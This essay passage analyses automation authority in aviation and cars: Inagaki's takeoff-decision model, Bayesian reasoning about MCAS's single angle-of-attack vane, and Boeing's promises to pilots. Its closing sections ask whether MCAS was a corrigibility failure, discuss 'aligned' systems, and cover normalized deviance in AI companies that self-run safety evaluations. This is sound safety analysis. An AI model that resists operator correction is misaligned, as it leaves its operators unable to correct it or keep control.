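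Inagaki's best case for giving the machine authority is an engine failure during takeoff. Crews calculate a decision speed, V1, for each takeoff. They should stop if an engine fails below V1 and continue if it fails above V1, because by then they may not have enough runway left to stop.

The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake. Suppose an aircraft is gaining 4 knots per second and is 5 knots below V1 when the alert sounds. A pilot who hesitates for two seconds will be 3 knots above V1, and by then stopping will be the wrong decision.

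Inagaki modeled the decision with three assumptions:

- The sensor can give a false alert.
- The pilot can misread the situation or be unable to decide, because a burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the circumstances.

He then compared the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. An earlier paper by Inagaki states the general result that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

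Better displays could reduce the need for the computer to take over. An "Engine failure" alert calls for aborting the takeoff below V1 and continuing it above V1, so the pilot has to interpret the alert. A display showing "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. Inagaki found that pilots could keep authority throughout the takeoff only with a display of this kind. But in Inagaki's experiments with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

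The model's result depends on the losses assigned to each outcome and on how often pilots hesitate, so a different airport or crew could move the boundaries. The result also does little to justify MCAS. A two-second delay during takeoff can cause a crash, but MCAS had time to compare the two angle-of-attack vanes, because waiting would only have left the control column lighter for a moment.

### Warning, resisting or blocking

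*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) applies similar reasoning to cars. It considers a driver who omits a necessary action, by failing to brake when the car ahead slows suddenly, and one who begins a dangerous action, by starting to change lanes in front of a faster car. MCAS and the stall limits on Airbus and Boeing aircraft address the second kind of error, since they oppose something the pilot is doing.

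For the lane change, the computer can sound a warning, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection) or ignore the driver's steering for a moment (hard protection). Let d be the probability that the computer detects the lane change, s the probability that it recognizes the danger, and b the probability that the driver gives up on feeling the stiffer wheel. The chances of preventing an accident are:

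- with hard protection: d × s
- with soft protection: d × s × b

If d and s are both 95 percent and b is 80 percent, hard protection prevents 90 percent of these accidents and soft protection prevents 72 percent. The formula for a warning is the same as for soft protection, except that the probability that the driver obeys the warning replaces b. Hard protection therefore does at least as well as the alternatives when the danger is real.

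Hard and soft protection interfere with safe lane changes equally often, but a driver can push through the stiff wheel of soft protection and cannot override the block imposed by hard protection. Hard protection can therefore prevent many more safe lane changes than dangerous ones. Suppose one lane change in 1,000 is dangerous and the computer mistakes 5 percent of safe ones for dangerous. In 100,000 lane changes, hard protection would stop 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,700 safe ones. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss the drawbacks of false interventions, but they analyze dangerous and safe situations separately, so their formulas do not show this imbalance.

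In driving simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change, even though the computer never made a mistake. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), Itoh, Inagaki and Moray had already cautioned that people may not accept a machine with this kind of authority even if safety requires it.

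Operators also have few chances to learn how an emergency function behaves. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, points out that drivers use cruise control every day but may never see automatic emergency braking work. MCAS was similar, because airline pilots rarely fly near a stall. They could have learned about it only from manuals and training, and Boeing had removed it from both.

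### How much does one high reading prove?

A high AoA reading can mean that the aircraft is close to a stall or that the vane is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a real threat by comparing how often each explanation would produce the reading:

P(threat | reading) = r × P(reading | threat) / [r × P(reading | threat) + (1 − r) × P(reading | no threat)]

Here r is the probability of a real stall threat on a given flight, with the flaps up and a pilot flying by hand.

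The published counts of damaged AoA sensors give no failure rate, so the closest sourced figure is the ceiling for Boeing's "major" hazard grade, one false activation in 100,000 flight hours. The calculation below uses one flight in 100,000 as an illustrative rate for a vane that reads falsely high, and the same rate for a vane that reads normal during a real threat. The rate of real threats is also illustrative, so the table gives results for two values:

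| Evidence | Probability of a real threat if one occurs every million flights | Probability if one occurs every 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| One vane reads high, with no comparison | 9% | 91% |
| Both vanes read high, and they fail independently | 99.99% | More than 99.99% |
| Both vanes read high, and one failure in 100 affects both in the same way | 91% | 99.9% |
| One vane reads high, the other normal | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

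How far a single high reading can be trusted depends almost entirely on how common real threats are. If real threats are ten times rarer than false readings, a high reading is false 10 times out of 11, even though the vane fails on only one flight in 100,000. A real threat is much more likely when both vanes read high, but the possibility that a shared cause such as ice has affected both limits the increase.

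When the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, a false alarm is far more likely than a real one under the assumptions in either column. The vanes disagreed on all three MAX flights, so comparing them could have shown that the alarm was probably false.

MCAS's repeated nose-down commands were no better supported than its first, because every activation relied on the same angle-of-attack (AoA) vane. If the aircraft is really close to a stall, lowering the nose should reduce the AoA, so a reading that stays high after a full nose-down command is a sign that the vane is wrong and a reason not to issue another command.

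### How sure does the machine have to be?

The probability of a threat is only half of the decision. Let q be that probability, H the harm of intervening wrongly and M the harm of failing to intervene when the threat is real. Intervening has an expected harm of (1 − q)H, and staying out has an expected harm of qM. Intervention is justified when:

q > H / (H + M)

If a false MCAS activation is 100 times as harmful as a missed one, q has to be above 99 percent. A single vane does not reach that level in either column of the table. Two vanes that agree reach it if they fail independently, but if they sometimes fail together, they reach it only when real threats are fairly common.

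Comparing the vanes was therefore not enough to make MCAS safe in every case, so Boeing also had to make false activations less harmful. The redesign did this by limiting how often and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. If a false activation is now no more harmful than a missed one, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and agreement between the two vanes is enough to exceed it in every case in the table.

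Airbus stall protection can be justified in acting on weaker evidence because failing to activate may cause a crash. If missing a stall is nine times as harmful as a false nose-down command, the system should act when the probability of a stall exceeds 10 percent. But a false command does more harm near the ground than at 37,000 feet, so this threshold should rise as the aircraft descends. The automation's appropriate level of authority can also change during a flight, as in Inagaki's model when an aircraft approaches V1, the takeoff decision speed.

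### Does the pilot's pull show that the machine is wrong?

The computer can infer very little from a steady pull on the column about whether the angle of attack is really high. Pilots usually have to pull to bring an aircraft close to a stall, so a designer would expect a pull during a real threat. Pilots also pull when a false reading causes the stabilizer to push the nose down. If a pull is equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the probability of a threat.

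On Air France 447, the copilot helped cause the stall by repeatedly pulling back on the sidestick. But the pilots of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 were right to pull back, because MCAS was driving them toward the ground. Letting pilots always override MCAS by pulling back would have disabled it in the high-speed turns for which Boeing designed it, but never letting them do so removed a safeguard when the angle-of-attack vane was wrong.

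Repeated nose-up trimming is better evidence that an activation is false. A pilot whose aircraft is pitching down for no apparent reason has good reason to trim up, but one who feels a real stall approaching has little reason to keep doing so. Suppose pilots would trim this way in one real threat out of ten and in nine false activations out of ten. Observing it would then divide the odds of a real threat by nine, lowering a probability of 9 percent to about 1 percent and one of 91 percent to 53 percent. Further trimming adds less evidence, because a pilot who has misunderstood the situation may keep making the same mistake. But the captain of Lion Air 610 trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times, and each correction reset the software so that it could activate again.

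The aircraft also had evidence against the vane's reading that did not depend on the pilots. At the first activation on Ethiopian 302, it was flying at 267 knots. If its stall speed in level flight was 160 knots, the wing could have stalled only at a load of (267/160)², or about 2.8 g. The load in roughly level flight is close to 1 g, so an acceleration measurement would have contradicted the vane's reading. A wing can also stall at 1 g if the aircraft is slow enough. Comparing load with airspeed would have allowed for this, unlike the load threshold that Boeing removed in 2016.

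Even when an automated system cannot determine whether it or its operator is right, it should not simply push harder. Inagaki describes an Airbus A300-600R that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The pilot had unintentionally selected the go-around mode, so the autopilot commanded a climb while he was trying to land. The autopilot counteracted his push on the controls as if it were a disturbance, and he pushed harder. The autopilot was correctly following its last instruction, but the pilot's continued force was good evidence that he did not want to go around.

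Automation that yields to the pilot can also be dangerous if the crew do not notice. Also in 1994, an Aeroflot Airbus A310 crashed after a pilot's teenage son, sitting at the controls, turned the wheel far enough to disconnect part of the autopilot. A light came on, but no alarm sounded, and the pilots did not realize in time that they had to fly the aircraft themselves.

### What did pilots expect of the MAX?

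Pilots can judge whether to resist an automatic system only if they know what it is supposed to do. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) examines this problem with promise theory, a method for describing how people and machines depend on one another. A promise is a statement of what one party intends to do, and the others judge whether it has kept that promise. The method also records who knows about each promise and who relies on it.

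By one account, Boeing made two conflicting promises. It promised airlines, with pilots' knowledge, that the MAX would fly like the NG and that NG pilots would not need simulator training. It promised the FAA that MCAS would handle the differences so well that pilots would not need to know it existed. Pilots did not know of the second promise, so they could not tell when Boeing had broken it. They had reason to believe that pulling back on the control column would still stop nose-down trim, as it did on the NG.

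Boeing also had a financial reason to keep its promise about training. According to Bergstra and Burgess, Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Pilots and engineers also assumed that the manual trim wheel would remain a reliable backup because the 737 had a long safety record. But runaway stabilizers had become rare, so few people had tested that assumption, and MCAS introduced a new way for the stabilizer to move too far. The MAX's wheel was also slightly smaller than the 737 NG's, which made it harder to turn.

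In promise theory's terms, two vanes promised data, but MCAS accepted data from only one. Bergstra and Burgess argue that simply counting the promises offered and accepted would have revealed the flaw.

They inferred many of the promises from public information, and acknowledge that Boeing might not have made them in those words. They treat the missing AOA DISAGREE message as a deliberate choice to avoid overloading pilots, but it was a software error. They also write that MCAS operated with the flaps down, when it operated only with them up. These errors don't affect their main point that Boeing relied on pilots to correct a system it had chosen not to tell them about.

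### Was MCAS a failure of corrigibility?

Some writers on AI safety use MCAS as an example of a failure of corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction from its operators. They compare MCAS with a car's cruise control, which disengages when the driver brakes. MCAS kept activating even when the pilots of a MAX pulled the nose up.

MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, so engaging the autopilot would have disabled it. The claim in one version of this argument that pilots had to disengage the autopilot to stop MCAS is therefore wrong. The cutout switches were the reliable way to stop it. The comparison with cruise control is also incomplete, because the thumb switches did interrupt MCAS immediately. MCAS was more like a cruise control that stops when the driver brakes and switches itself back on five seconds later.

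The accidents came from a false input and a bad design, and there are good reasons not to call MCAS's behavior incorrigibility. In AI safety, that term usually concerns an agent that might resist correction because the correction would interfere with its goals. MCAS had no goals and no model of the pilot. It could not disable the cutout switches, and it did nothing to prevent Boeing from changing its software.

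Operators need to be able to correct a system whatever makes it unresponsive, because a crew losing altitude is in the same danger whether or not the software has motives. On the MAX, pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. The cutout switches stopped it, but using them could leave the crew unable to retrim the aircraft.

MCAS is therefore better described as a design that makes correction too difficult than as a machine that resists its operators. The problem is hard to solve because a system meant to restrain an operator cannot give way to every input, as some inputs are the errors it is supposed to prevent. The designer has to provide at least one clear way to stop the system that does not look like such an error and that leaves the operator with working controls.

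### Was MCAS an aligned system that killed people?

Another argument from AI safety is that MCAS was an aligned system that killed people, where "aligned" means trying to do what people want. MCAS supposedly did what its designers intended but received false information, so the accidents show that alignment alone does not make a system safe.

A system with the right purpose can still do great harm if its information is wrong, but MCAS is an imperfect example of this. It did what Boeing had programmed it to do, but not what Boeing wanted. The House Transportation Committee concluded that MCAS violated Boeing's own design requirements on the accident flights. "Trying" is also a poor word for what MCAS did, since it only compared numbers and moved a motor.

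Boeing's engineers had raised the possibility of a faulty vane during development, so the argument's description of the false reading as an unlikely misfortune for which the designers were not exactly to blame is inaccurate. Its claim that neither crew could stop MCAS is also inaccurate. The Ethiopian crew stopped it with the cutout switches but could not then retrim the aircraft.

Defenders of this view call only the software aligned. They accept that the aircraft as a whole was not, because it included the faulty sensor. Judging the software alone leaves out the most important decision, which was to connect it to one vane and let it act without checking the other.

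### Was it normalized deviance?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks at the organizations behind the MAX rather than at the software. Deviance is normalized when an organization gradually comes to treat a breach of its safety standards as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. NASA's engineers had seen erosion in the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable.

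Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms, and the MAX's history supports three of them well:

- **Production pressure:** Boeing was competing with the A320neo and wanted to avoid simulator training.
- **Structural secrecy,** in which an organization's divisions keep safety information from the people who need it: the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor.
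- **Weaker independent oversight:** the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing.

The fourth mechanism, false confidence from past success, fits this case less well. MCAS was new to commercial aircraft, so it had no long record of false activations that ended safely. The closest parallel is Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within seconds. Earlier 737s had made that assumption seem safe, and Boeing kept it after a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Normalized deviance explains that decision better than it explains the reliance on a single sensor, which Boeing's hazard grade allowed from the start.

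The paper also states that the pilots on both flights could not override MCAS, but the captain of Lion Air 610 did so repeatedly for about five minutes. The problem was that his corrections did not last.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies now face all four mechanisms at once, partly because the companies define and run the safety evaluations that are supposed to constrain them. They compare this with Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. They acknowledge that their evidence also fits companies learning under difficult conditions, and propose checking what leads companies to revise their safety policies. Revisions made mainly in response to new safety findings would probably indicate learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves would suggest normalization. The historical cases cannot settle this, because Barkett and colleagues chose only organizations that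 had already suffered a disaster.
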